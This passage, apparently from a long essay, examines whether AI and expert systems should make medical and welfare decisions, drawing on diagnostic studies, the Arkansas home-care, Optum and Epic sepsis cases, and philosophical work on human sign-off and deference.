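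The emergency experiment is the strongest of the five, because the researchers chose patients at random from a large teaching hospital and used the records as the staff had left them. Two experienced physicians and the model each gave a second opinion from the same information, and other physicians scored the answers without knowing the source. The model was right or very close for 51 of the 76 patients (67%), against 42 (55%) for the better physician. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians*, reports about 50% for the other physician. But nobody treated a patient on the model's advice, so the experiment did not test what would have happened if the model had been in charge.

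Microsoft has reported an even larger lead with a tool that simulates a panel of experts and works through a case step by step. The tool diagnosed 83% of a set of complex cases, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. An earlier paper on the project, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), reasonably asks whether it is fairer to compare a model that has knowledge of every specialty with one doctor or with a whole hospital team. The paper's cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are hard, and its doctors had to work without colleagues or textbooks. In practice, a generalist would send many of these patients to a specialist.

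A comparison between doctors and models can depend as much on which doctor is chosen as on which model. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) describes a test on real chest pain cases in which each finding stays hidden until someone asks for it. Four emergency physicians in China worked through 307 cases between them. They missed a dangerous diagnosis in 33.6% of cases on average, but individual rates ranged from 25.6% to 50%, a wider spread than among the models. A model that missed 35% would look better than one of these physicians and worse than another. The physicians were using an unfamiliar program, so these rates probably exaggerate how often they miss dangerous diagnoses at work.

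The models in that test tended to make the mistake of letting a single result decide the case. When they missed a heart attack, they had typically looked at about one of the three available measurements of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. An emergency physician starts from the patient's history and watches whether the level is rising. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes a similar problem with older prediction programs. A patient who is getting worse and one who is recovering may at some point have identical measurements. A program given only those measurements will make the same prediction for both, though the first will soon need intensive care and the second is nearly ready to go home.

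Sokol and colleagues also point out that a test can overstate a program's performance. Researchers working from old records sometimes enter a blood result at the time a nurse drew the sample, even though the result came back later. The program is then using information it would not yet have on a ward, so its score is weak evidence of how it would do there.

### From better answers to better health

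In August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argued from results like these, in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect AI alone to give better care than doctors, even doctors who use AI. Vinod Khosla, one of the four authors, is a venture capitalist and an early investor in OpenAI.

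The American Medical Association objected to the essay, according to *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper* (Landymore, 2026). Its chief executive, John Whyte, complained that some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded trials, and that some contradicted the essay's conclusion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). He also cited research in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. A model that diagnoses well from a doctor's notes may do worse when the patient has to supply the facts.

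A more basic problem is that doing a task well may not make patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* draws on the long effort to measure hospital quality, in which managers often found that better process scores did not lead to better results for patients. Ranji's example is a randomised trial of a language model that advised clinicians in Kenyan primary care. The clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans better, but treatment failed about as often as it did without the model.

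An earlier Kenyan study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), found much the same. It compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a language model checking their work and others didn't. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the model. When the clinics later contacted patients, 3.8% of those in that group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A plausible explanation is that most primary care patients recover anyway, so even a real reduction in errors is hard to detect in their health. Clinicians made the final decisions in both Kenyan studies, so neither shows what would happen if the model decided alone.

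Older and narrower systems have come closer to a proper test. Poller and colleagues (2008) ran an international trial of programs that set doses of blood-thinning drugs. They randomly assigned 13,219 patients to have their doses set either with a program's help or by experienced medical staff. Patients in the program group stayed in the safe range longer. They also had somewhat fewer events such as bleeds and clots, though across all patients the difference could have been chance. Among the 3,209 patients being treated for clots in the legs or lungs, such events were 24% less common in the program group. This is better evidence for delegating than any of the diagnosis scores, because it compares what happened to patients under each arrangement. It supports delegating only the choice of dose, because that is the only decision the trial tested.

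### Why fewer mistakes can do more harm

A system can make fewer mistakes than people and still do more damage. Suppose a health service makes 10,000 decisions a year. People get 8% of them wrong, and each mistake does an average of 1 unit of harm. A system gets only 5% wrong, but its mistakes do an average of 2 units of harm. The totals are

people: 10,000 × 0.08 × 1 = 800

system: 10,000 × 0.05 × 2 = 1,000.

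The service would make 300 fewer mistakes but cause 25% more harm. In general, a system reduces harm only if its error rate times the average harm of its errors is lower than the same product for people. At these error rates, the system's average mistake must be less than 1.6 times as harmful as a person's.

This can happen even if only some of the system's mistakes are worse. Of its 500 mistakes, 450 might do 1 unit of harm each and the other 50 might do 11 units each, which also totals 1,000. A test that only counted errors wouldn't distinguish the 50 most harmful ones. If the service examined those separately, it might find that nearly all involved pregnant patients. It could then send pregnant patients to a doctor and leave the rest to the system. Provided the group was small, total harm would fall to roughly 500, well below the total for people working alone.

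Researchers have begun to measure harm directly. The *Nature Medicine* comment describes NOHARM, a test built from 100 real cases in which primary care doctors consulted specialists. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do, including the harm of leaving something out. Across 31 language models, the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Models that did well on tests of medical knowledge were only moderately likely to do well on this one. Discussing his own study, Peter Brodeur told eWeek that a model might name the right diagnosis but also recommend needless tests that expose the patient to harm.

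Like the vendor's treatment threshold, these totals depend on somebody's judgement of how bad each mistake is. If a committee decided that the system's average mistake was only 1.5 times as bad as a person's, its total would drop to 750 and the system would win. Testing can't settle that disagreement. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes a commentary by two physicians, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman. Rodman is also a senior author on Brodeur's study, so he is unlikely to underrate the models. He and Parsons argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. A patient's goals may differ from those that a drug trial measured, and so "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine."

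The error count leaves out other benefits and drawbacks. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, expects AI to become good at making sense of messy real cases, but thinks patients will still value much of what doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments. Moor thought the pleasure and freedom of making our own choices also matter, though saving many lives could outweigh them. But he also saw that if a job is dull or dangerous enough, it may be right to spare people from it by giving it to a computer that does it slightly worse.

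### How much better should a system be?

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) would keep decision tools out of high-stakes work, apart from some special cases, unless the tools are significantly better than people at the task. Their reason is that people who supervise a system that is usually right tend to stop checking it. They think the danger is greatest when a system is good enough to win people's trust but still makes important mistakes, because users stay alert when a system is obviously unreliable, and a nearly perfect system hardly needs supervision.

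The argument from inattention is good against some systems but weaker against others. Suppose doctors err in 8% of cases and a system errs in 10%, and a hospital buys the system because it expects its doctors to catch half of the system's errors. That would lower the error rate to 5%, but if the doctors stop checking, the rate is 10% and patients are worse off than before. If the system errs in only 7% of cases, patients are better off than before even if the doctors accept every recommendation, as long as the mistakes are equally harmful. Inattention then wastes the possible benefit of checking but doesn't leave patients worse off. So the argument supports requiring a system to be better than people without anyone catching its mistakes, but it doesn't explain why the system must be much better.

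Waiting for a much better system also harms people. If there are 10,000 decisions a year and all mistakes are equally harmful, refusing the system with a 7% error rate leads to 100 avoidable mistakes each year. If a regulator insisted on 4%, and developers took three years to reach it, 300 people would suffer from mistakes that the available system would have avoided. These people are easy to overlook because nobody can tell which of the 800 mistakes made each year the system would have prevented, whereas a patient whom the system harms can be identified and may sue.

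A better reason to demand a margin is that the record is uncertain. If a system errs in 7% of 300 test cases, its true error rate could easily be anywhere from 4% to 10%, so the test can't show that it beats people who err in 8%. Narrowing the range to between 6.5% and 7.5% would take about 10,000 cases, and many of the medical comparisons involve a few hundred at most. A large margin is less likely to be due to luck, and it leaves some room for differences between the ward and the test. The required margin can shrink as evidence accumulates. A hospital could run the system silently alongside its doctors for a year and compare their decisions before letting it act.

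The right margin also depends on how well people do now. Sokol and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 2% in visual specialties such as radiology and dermatology, and about 15% in many other areas of medicine. Halving a 1.5% error rate would prevent 75 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, and halving a 15% rate would prevent 750. A rule that requires the same proportional improvement everywhere would treat these as equally good, even though the second prevents ten times as many mistakes. The system should also be compared with the people actually available. In a clinic with no specialist, a system only as good as the resident in MYCIN's evaluation could still improve on an untrained guess, while a teaching hospital would be right to turn it down.

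An institution can often avoid choosing between a risky launch and a long wait by limiting what the system may decide. Zerilli and colleagues praise a program that New Zealand's public accident insurer designed in 2018 to handle part of its roughly two million claims a year. The insurer accepts about 96% of claims, so a program that approved everything would agree with the staff 96% of the time and still be useless for judging difficult cases. The insurer allowed its program to approve straightforward claims but not to refuse any, and staff handle the claims it can't approve. If the program makes a mistake, the insurer may pay for an injury it should not have covered, but no injured person loses a payment because of the program's decision.

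## What is lost when expert knowledge is put into a machine?

Some of what a specialist knows never gets into the program, and users may not notice because the program gives an answer anyway. The New Zealand insurer could limit its program to straightforward claims because its staff already knew what makes a claim difficult. An institution that doesn't know what its system leaves out can't set that limit correctly.

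*Benefits and Risks of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a 1989 book by a working party of the Council for Science and Society, a British body, identified five weak points in these systems. *Expert systems present a moral maze* (Tebbutt, 1989), a review for computer dealers, lists them. The stored information may be wrong, or the rules unreliable. A word may have one meaning in the system and another for its user. An unexpected input may make the program go wrong. And people affected by a conclusion may not share the values behind it. All five weaknesses still apply, both to systems that learn from data and to those with written rules.

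### What doesn't reach the program

Experts can do many things they can't explain. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and one of his examples was recognising a face. This is a problem for knowledge engineers, who start by asking experts to explain what they do. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argued that experts pressed to state their rules fall back on a beginner's rules, because experts mostly just recognise what kind of case it is. MYCIN's good ratings against the Stanford specialists suggest that the Dreyfuses overstated this, at least for choosing antibiotics. But MYCIN worked from written summaries, so a doctor had already examined the patient and decided what to write down.

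*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in intensive care for newborns who could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back. At first the nurses couldn't say how. When researchers took them through particular cases in detail, they named a range of signs, including some that were not in the medical literature. Detailed interviews can therefore recover some tacit knowledge. Not all of it is worth recovering, since formulas often do well by avoiding clinicians' inconsistency. Kahneman and Klein think intuition deserves trust only where the same signs reliably go with the same outcomes and people find out whether they were right.

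Rules also don't cover every case. Lenat gave the example of a skin disease program that might diagnose measles when given the details of a rusty car. In a real case from Arkansas, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, a program reduced an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". The entry was true, and the program presumably handled it as its designers intended, but a nurse in the room would have seen that the patient had no foot problems because of the amputation.

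Experts also disagree, and a program usually has to follow one view. MYCIN's evaluators were divided over one patient's penicillin treatment, and a builder who needs a rule for similar patients has to choose between their views. The doctor who uses the program then sees a recommendation with no sign that half the specialists would reject it, whereas a patient who consults two doctors may hear both views.

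Knowledge also goes out of date. A specialist hears about a new drug or a change in the law from colleagues, but a program stays the same until someone changes it. In 2011 Idaho adopted a tool that set budgets for the home care of disabled people. Brown, Richardson and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, report that the state knew the tool needed recalibrating every year to keep up with costs, but didn't do it. If the price of care rises by 3% a year, a budget fixed for five years buys about 14% less care by the end, even though nobody decided to cut it.

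Finally, a program repeats its mistakes for everyone who uses it. In the mid-2000s, coders put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system. The legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron found that these errors denied pregnant women Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. Her work appears in the University of Michigan's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*.

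Copying matters even when the program errs no more often than a person. Suppose doctors err independently in 5% of cases. A patient who sees two doctors has a 0.25% chance (0.05 × 0.05) of getting two wrong answers. If both doctors follow the same program, and it also errs in 5% of cases, the chance is 5%, because both give the program's answer. Real doctors' errors overlap, since some cases are hard for every doctor, so the true difference is smaller. Correct rules are just as easy to copy. Colorado could in principle fix a rule once for every later applicant, which is much quicker than retraining hundreds of caseworkers, but only after someone noticed the mistake.

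### Thompson's argument about testing

Testing is the obvious way to notice. Henry Thompson, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, argued that for many systems it can't do the job. Thompson (1985), in *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, starts from the fact that doctors and pilots must pass through training and evaluation before they may act unsupervised, and asks what could play that part for a machine. His argument runs roughly as follows:

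1. People who build a system for a special purpose must choose which features of a situation it will take into account. That choice is part of the specification.
2. A trial under real conditions might expose a bad choice. But some situations are impossible to stage, and in others a failure would cost too much.
3. That leaves simulation. The people who write the simulated cases describe them using the same categories as the specification.
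4. So a simulated test can show that the system does what the specification requires, but it can't show that the specification left out nothing relevant.
5. People can bring in a feature that normally doesn't matter. A special-purpose system can't.
6. So unless someone can show that the specification is complete, the system shouldn't act alone.

A thermostat can be trusted to turn the heating on or off according to temperature, because temperature is obviously almost always the only thing that matters and a mistake does little harm. Few tasks are like this. Thompson thought that for anything much more complicated, someone can always ask "But what if...?" and name a feature that the specification omits.

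His example of what can go wrong is a 1960 alert from the American early-warning system for ballistic missiles. The system was working as specified, but it treated radar echoes from the rising moon as an attack. The designers could have run thousands of simulated attacks and false alarms without finding the fault, because they would have included the moon only if they had already thought of it. By the usual account, officers doubted the alert partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. His visit was good evidence against an attack, but no radar engineer would have listed it as an input.

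Steps 3 and 4 seem right, and they apply well beyond missiles. The final step is too strong. Thompson partly concedes this in a footnote, where he weighs the risk of failure against the benefits of automation. He thought automatic control of the power grid was probably worth its risks, despite the 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States, but automatic missile launch was not. By that standard, an incomplete specification is tolerable if the omissions rarely matter and do limited damage.

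A field trial can help estimate what is lost, but only for common omissions. If an omitted feature matters in one case in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of including no such case.

Step 5 also has a drawback, because the freedom that let the officers discount the moon also lets a doctor discount a sound prediction on a hunch. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a given night. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many such exceptions, and do worse than if they had followed it.

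### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers to visit disabled and elderly people who would otherwise need a nursing home. A nurse used to assess each person and set the weekly hours using her judgement. In January 2016, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the state switched to a method called Resource Utilization Groups. Nurses now worked through 286 questions on a computer, and the program sorted people into levels of need, each with a standard number of hours, according to a *Guardian* report in the AI Incident Database.

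Officials defended the change by saying that the old system left room for favouritism. That is a reasonable concern, because assessors had wide leeway and could give different hours to two people with the same needs. The recipients replied that nobody had shown such bias in Arkansas.

The program failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which left hundreds of people with too few hours, according to The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020). The Markup attributes the failure to the company that implemented the tool, while AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) attributes it to the underlying framework and also mentions several coding errors. The difference matters for Thompson's argument because checking the program against its specification would catch a coding error, but would not catch the omission of cerebral palsy if the specification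 also left it out.

Brown and colleagues report that Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with eating and dressing, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32, although his condition hadn't changed. He and the others who sued the state said they had lost 43% of their hours on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the plaintiffs' side, estimates that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people in the program faced cuts. Some of the cuts may not have been mistakes, since some nurses may have been generous, and officials said many people's hours went up. But recipients complained that the state couldn't produce figures for either the increases or the cuts.

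The state had not projected the size of the cuts before it made them, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Officials could easily have tested the program by running it on the previous year's recipients and comparing its hours with the nurses'. This would have avoided Thompson's problem, because the nurses' figures didn't come from the program's categories. A drop of 24 hours for a man whose condition was stable would have given someone a reason to look at how the program treated cerebral palsy. Instead, the plaintiffs' side discovered the omission only when it examined the code and documents during the lawsuit.

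The state was slow to make corrections and did so under outside pressure. According to the plaintiffs, press coverage pushed it to fix some errors. In May 2018 a state court barred Arkansas from using the method for anyone until it adopted the rule properly, because the public notice hadn't explained how significant the change was. The ruling didn't decide how many hours anyone needed. The state moved to another system in 2019, and Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who led the case, told The Markup that the new assessment removed about 30% of the people who had previously qualified.

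Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who helped design the tool, defended its method but not how Arkansas used it. He had advised the state to phase in changes for existing recipients and to let people adjust the results. Allowing adjustments would have restored some of the nurse's freedom to take into account what the questions missed.

### Spending in place of need

The Arkansas program left out illnesses. A program sold by the American company Optum had the subtler fault of predicting the wrong thing. Hospitals used it to find patients with complex needs who would benefit from extra care, such as more time with nurses. Its builders had it predict patients' future medical costs as a stand-in for need, a natural choice because sick people's care generally costs more and insurers already hold the data. The program did not use race.

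The builders left out illness that doesn't lead to spending. Suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions. One sees doctors easily and will cost $12,000 next year. The other struggles to get appointments and will cost $9,000. If a program predicts both costs perfectly and offers extra care only to patients above $10,000, only the first patient will be offered it.

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found this pattern at a large teaching hospital. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic referral, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the threshold. That share rose to 46.5% in a simulation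 that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The Markup lists possible reasons for the difference in spending, including poverty, poorer access to care and discrimination by doctors.

The program would have passed a test that compared predicted with actual costs, even with ten million more patients, because it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. So Thompson's fourth step doesn't depend on the cases being simulated, because a test on real patients misses the same kind of fault if it takes its measure of success from the specification. Obermeyer's group found the fault by comparing the scores with the patients' actual illnesses.

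They also worked with the company on a correction. The company confirmed the bias in its own national data on 3.7 million patients. When they changed the target from cost alone to a mixture of cost and health, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. This version was experimental, so the figure shows how much the choice of target mattered, not what hospitals went on to use.

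### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Epic used billing codes to define sepsis in the training data for its prediction model. A researcher who co-wrote a 2021 study of the model called these codes "imprecise" in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model also used antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order may give the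 doctor little new information.

Researchers often measure such models by the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic's fact sheet gave figures between 0.76 and 0.83. The 2021 study, which covered nearly 40,000 hospital stays in Michigan, found 0.63, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

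*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the figure ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across several outside tests. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A good warning would be especially useful at those hospitals.

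Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own records. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. This is an improvement, though most alerts are still false. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

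The correction has also been slow to spread. In August 2025, 95 organisations used the new version, but more than 100 still used the old one.

Even this careful test has gaps of the kind that worried Thompson. It counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so it couldn't reveal cases that both the doctors and the model missed. It also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour at the hospital before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the scores at that point. These patients made up 30% of those with sepsis at Michigan.

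Specialists don't agree on what sepsis is, either. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently on 198,494 visits in Massachusetts and scored it against three established definitions. The definition common in research gave 5,832 cases and a score of 0.89, the one for tracking public health gave 3,881 and 0.85, and the one for reporting hospital quality gave 2,366 and 0.94. Epic had trained the model on the research definition, and so chose that definition for every hospital that installed it. A doctor thinking of another definition may read the same alert differently, which is the mismatch of meanings that the 1989 book warned about.

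### Do learned systems escape the problem?

Learned systems avoid the bottleneck of interviewing experts. A model trained on records can pick up signs that no specialist would think to mention, and nobody has to turn them into rules. But people still choose the model's inputs and what it should predict, and those choices caused much of the harm in the Optum and Epic cases. People also have to find a learned system's gaps from its behaviour, because they can't read through its weights and notice that there is no rule for amputees.

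An overall score can hide those gaps. Under the research definition of sepsis, Epic's second version scored 0.92 for patients who went home from the emergency department but only 0.75 for those who were admitted from it. The overall score was high partly because two-thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home, and most of those patients were easy to tell apart from the seriously ill. Under the public health definition, the model scored only 0.60 for patients admitted after an operation. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in performance over time, but their study lasted less than six months.

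Language models are a better answer to Thompson because nobody has to list in advance the considerations they may raise. If a patient's notes mention an amputation, a language model can connect that with an entry about foot problems, or ask about it. This meets much of step 5, as long as the relevant fact is in what the model can read. If the form had no space for that fact, the model would miss it, just as the program in Arkansas did.

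It is harder to show that a model will do this reliably. Bedi and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 68 medical exam questions and replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". The medicine stayed the same, so a doctor who understood the case should still have been able to answer. All six models scored worse, by about 9 to 38 percentage points. Models that reason at length before answering dropped least, and current models are considerably stronger than any of the six. The experiment still shows that a high exam score can depend on the familiar form of the questions, which is hard to tell from the score alone.

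Thompson foresaw this difficulty. He wrote that even if a machine had general intelligence, its ability to cope with the unexpected would be, almost by definition, impossible to test reliably. We mostly take this ability for granted in doctors and pilots because they are human. The only test he would trust was whether a machine could pass as human in ordinary life, and he thought this mattered most for judges. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) found that people took one model for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. That is a much weaker test than Thompson had in mind, and a model that converses convincingly might still fail to account for something as obvious as the moon.

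In *Artificial Decision-Making and Artificial Ethics* (1993), Omar Khalil, a researcher in information systems, gave three broader reasons for concern about letting expert systems decide: they lack human intelligence, they lack emotions and values, and they may contain intentional or accidental bias. The first reason has weakened the most, since language models now handle a range of problems that no system of 1993 could. The reason about bias has held up best, and the Optum program is almost a textbook example of the accidental kind. A system without values can still impose someone else's. Optum's score relied on the judgement that spending was a good enough measure of need, and patients had to live with that judgement whether or not anyone saw it as a moral one.

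Khalil concluded that expert systems should only advise. That rule might have saved Ledgerwood's hours, because a nurse could have restored them. It would have helped less with the sepsis cases that the first version of Epic's model missed, because that model already only advised. When it missed a case, doctors had no alert to question.

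## Does a person who must approve the decision still control it?

Khalil's rule that expert systems should only advise assumes that whoever receives the advice makes the decision. A doctor who must sign every prescription a program proposes formally makes the decision, but she controls it only if she can recognise a bad proposal and is free to reject it. If she has 30 seconds per patient and cannot see the program's reasoning, she may sign everything, and the program then effectively makes the decisions.

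Jeroen van den Hoven, a Dutch philosopher of technology, argued in 1998 that people in this position can lose even their moral responsibility for what they do. His conclusion is probably too strong, but he identifies the working conditions under which approving a decision gives a person no real control over it.

### Dependence and "epistemic enslavement"

Van den Hoven started from epistemic dependence, an idea that the philosopher John Hardwig described in 1985. A person is epistemically dependent on an expert if she has good reason to accept the expert's claim but can't assess it herself. Hardwig's example was his reliance on physicists for the truth of relativity theory. Such reliance is usually sensible. The nurse with the dosing program, for example, would be foolish to reject a dose merely because she couldn't have worked it out.

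Some workplaces make the dependence much harder to manage. Van den Hoven called them epistemic niches, and the philosopher Emma Rooksby (2009), in *How to be a responsible slave*, summarises the four conditions that together create one:

- Inscrutability: nobody can follow everything the computers are doing, because people can't get at it or because there is too much of it.
- Pressure: the user has to decide, has very little time, and can't bring in expertise from outside.
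- Error: the system may contain bugs or a mistaken model of the world, or may behave unpredictably once connected to other systems, and testing can't rule this out.
- Opacity: as a result, the user can't question the system in the way people question a human expert to find out how far to trust them.

In van den Hoven's terms, a user who depends on an expert system and works inside such a niche is epistemically enslaved to it. He then argued roughly as follows:

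1. An enslaved user doesn't know the grounds for the claims she acts on, so she lacks intellectual autonomy.
2. Without intellectual autonomy, she can't decide for herself what to do or fully justify her actions to others.
3. Deciding for oneself and accounting for one's actions are part of what makes someone a morally autonomous person.
4. So an enslaved user isn't morally responsible for a disaster that follows from the system's error, even if her own action caused it.

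In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, van den Hoven describes this as a drawback of "epistemic empowerment", his name for the way computers improve human reasoning. He warns that users may get to a point where "their cognitive reach exceeds their moral grasp". This complicates the hopeful view that expert systems spread power, because the dosing program lets the nurse do part of a specialist's work without enabling her to check it as a specialist would.

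### Rooksby's objections

Rooksby replies that people are in this condition all the time. A driver can't assess a mechanic's repair, the mechanic may have made a mistake, and the driver wouldn't know what to ask him. She analyses enslavement as ordinary dependence plus pressure to decide quickly. If that were enough to remove responsibility, people would be responsible for far less than we normally assume. But the comparison is more reassuring about responsibility than about control, because we wouldn't say that a driver controls the quality of his brakes just because he signed the garage's form.

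She also denies that the system compels anyone's beliefs, drawing on the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance. To believe something is to feel that it is true, whereas to accept it is to decide to use it as a premise, whatever one feels. An air traffic controller may see a plane heading for a runway while her screen shows the runway as clear. She may still believe her eyes but accept what is on the screen, because she knows it is generally more reliable than she is. If there is a crash, she can argue that it was rational to defer, but she can't claim that she was unable to think anything else.

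This is a good answer to van den Hoven's claim about the controller's mind, but it does little to protect the passengers. A controller who privately doubts the screen but acts on it anyway produces the same result as one who never looked out of the window. Whether her approval can stop an error therefore depends on whether she accepts what the screen shows.

Rooksby's strongest objection is that users still choose how to act on the information they receive. In a case van den Hoven had discussed, French police officers shot and killed a driver after a computer wrongly identified the car as stolen. Even if the officers had no way to check the record and good reason to trust it, they had no instruction from the computer to shoot, and Rooksby assumes they had less deadly options. Ignorance excuses an act only if the person couldn't reasonably have avoided the ignorance and, given that ignorance,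 couldn't have avoided the act. The officers could have avoided shooting, so their ignorance doesn't excuse them, even if they couldn't reasonably have avoided it.

How much discretion a user keeps therefore depends largely on whether the system outputs a fact or a decision. "This car is stolen" is a fact, and the user must still decide whether to follow the car, stop it or draw a gun. "Renew this prescription" or "end this patient's cover on Friday" is already a decision, and the user can only agree or refuse. Rooksby accepts that a user who gets orders from a system may have no reasonable alternative to obeying them. Many systems that require human approval today produce outputs that are closer to orders than to facts.

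### When a doctor ought to comply

In *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025) argue that a clinician who can't assess a system's output on the spot may have a moral obligation to follow it, because rejecting it would expose the patient to a risk that she couldn't justify at the time. They call this harmful epistemic dependence. Unlike van den Hoven's earlier work, the argument doesn't rely on the idea that users can't think for themselves.

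A person who must approve a system's decisions can become obliged to defer to it when it is more accurate than they are. Suppose a system correctly answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether to start a drug, in 92% of difficult cases. A doctor working alone gets 85% right, and the two make their mistakes independently. In 1,000 cases they will disagree about 206 times. The system will be right in 138 of those disagreements (1,000 × 0.92 × 0.15) and the doctor in 68 (1,000 × 0.08 × 0.85). If she can't tell which disagreements she is right about, following her own view every time means being wrong in about two-thirds of them.

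A person who must approve the decision can still formally override the system, but she would usually be wrong to do so. The philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch similarly argued in 2021 that a doctor who takes her duty to the evidence seriously will align her verdict with a superior system's, and they worried that this would damage patient-centred medicine.

The reasoning is a version of Raz's argument about authority. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects the parallel claim that the output of a more reliable AI system should replace its user's own reasons. He thinks a user should defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage, but should treat its output as one weighty reason among others. She should withhold or reconsider her deference if the question falls outside the area in which the system has been shown to be reliable, if there is evidence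 of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable person or system gives a different answer, or if she has a reason that the system's output plausibly doesn't reflect. The officers who doubted the 1960 missile alert had a reason of that last kind, because the warning system had no information about Khrushchev's travels.

Lange's conditions help the doctor sort the 206 disagreements only if she can apply them. If the screen shows only a dose, the nurse can't tell whether the program used last night's kidney test, so she may override a dose that already reflects the test or trust one that doesn't.

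The obligation is also weaker where there is no single right answer. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. A system that performs about as well as human clinicians recommends a full dose of a blood thinner. An experienced doctor would rather give no drug and watch closely. The patient is stable and, after bad experiences, afraid of bleeding. Guidelines don't settle the matter. The system can compare this patient with many similar ones, but the data it can use may not include the fear of bleeding. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma criticise three simple rules: always defer to the system, let the clinician overrule it, or ask another doctor to break the tie. Doctor and system may both be partly right, and discussing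 why they disagree may be more useful than choosing between them.

When a system is better than the doctor and she has nothing to add, following it is good for the patient. The harm comes when a hospital counts her approval as a safeguard. It may have relaxed other checks because a doctor signs off on everything, even though her signature adds almost no information. Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven conclude that designing the niche better can address the problem.

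### Do doctors catch wrong advice?

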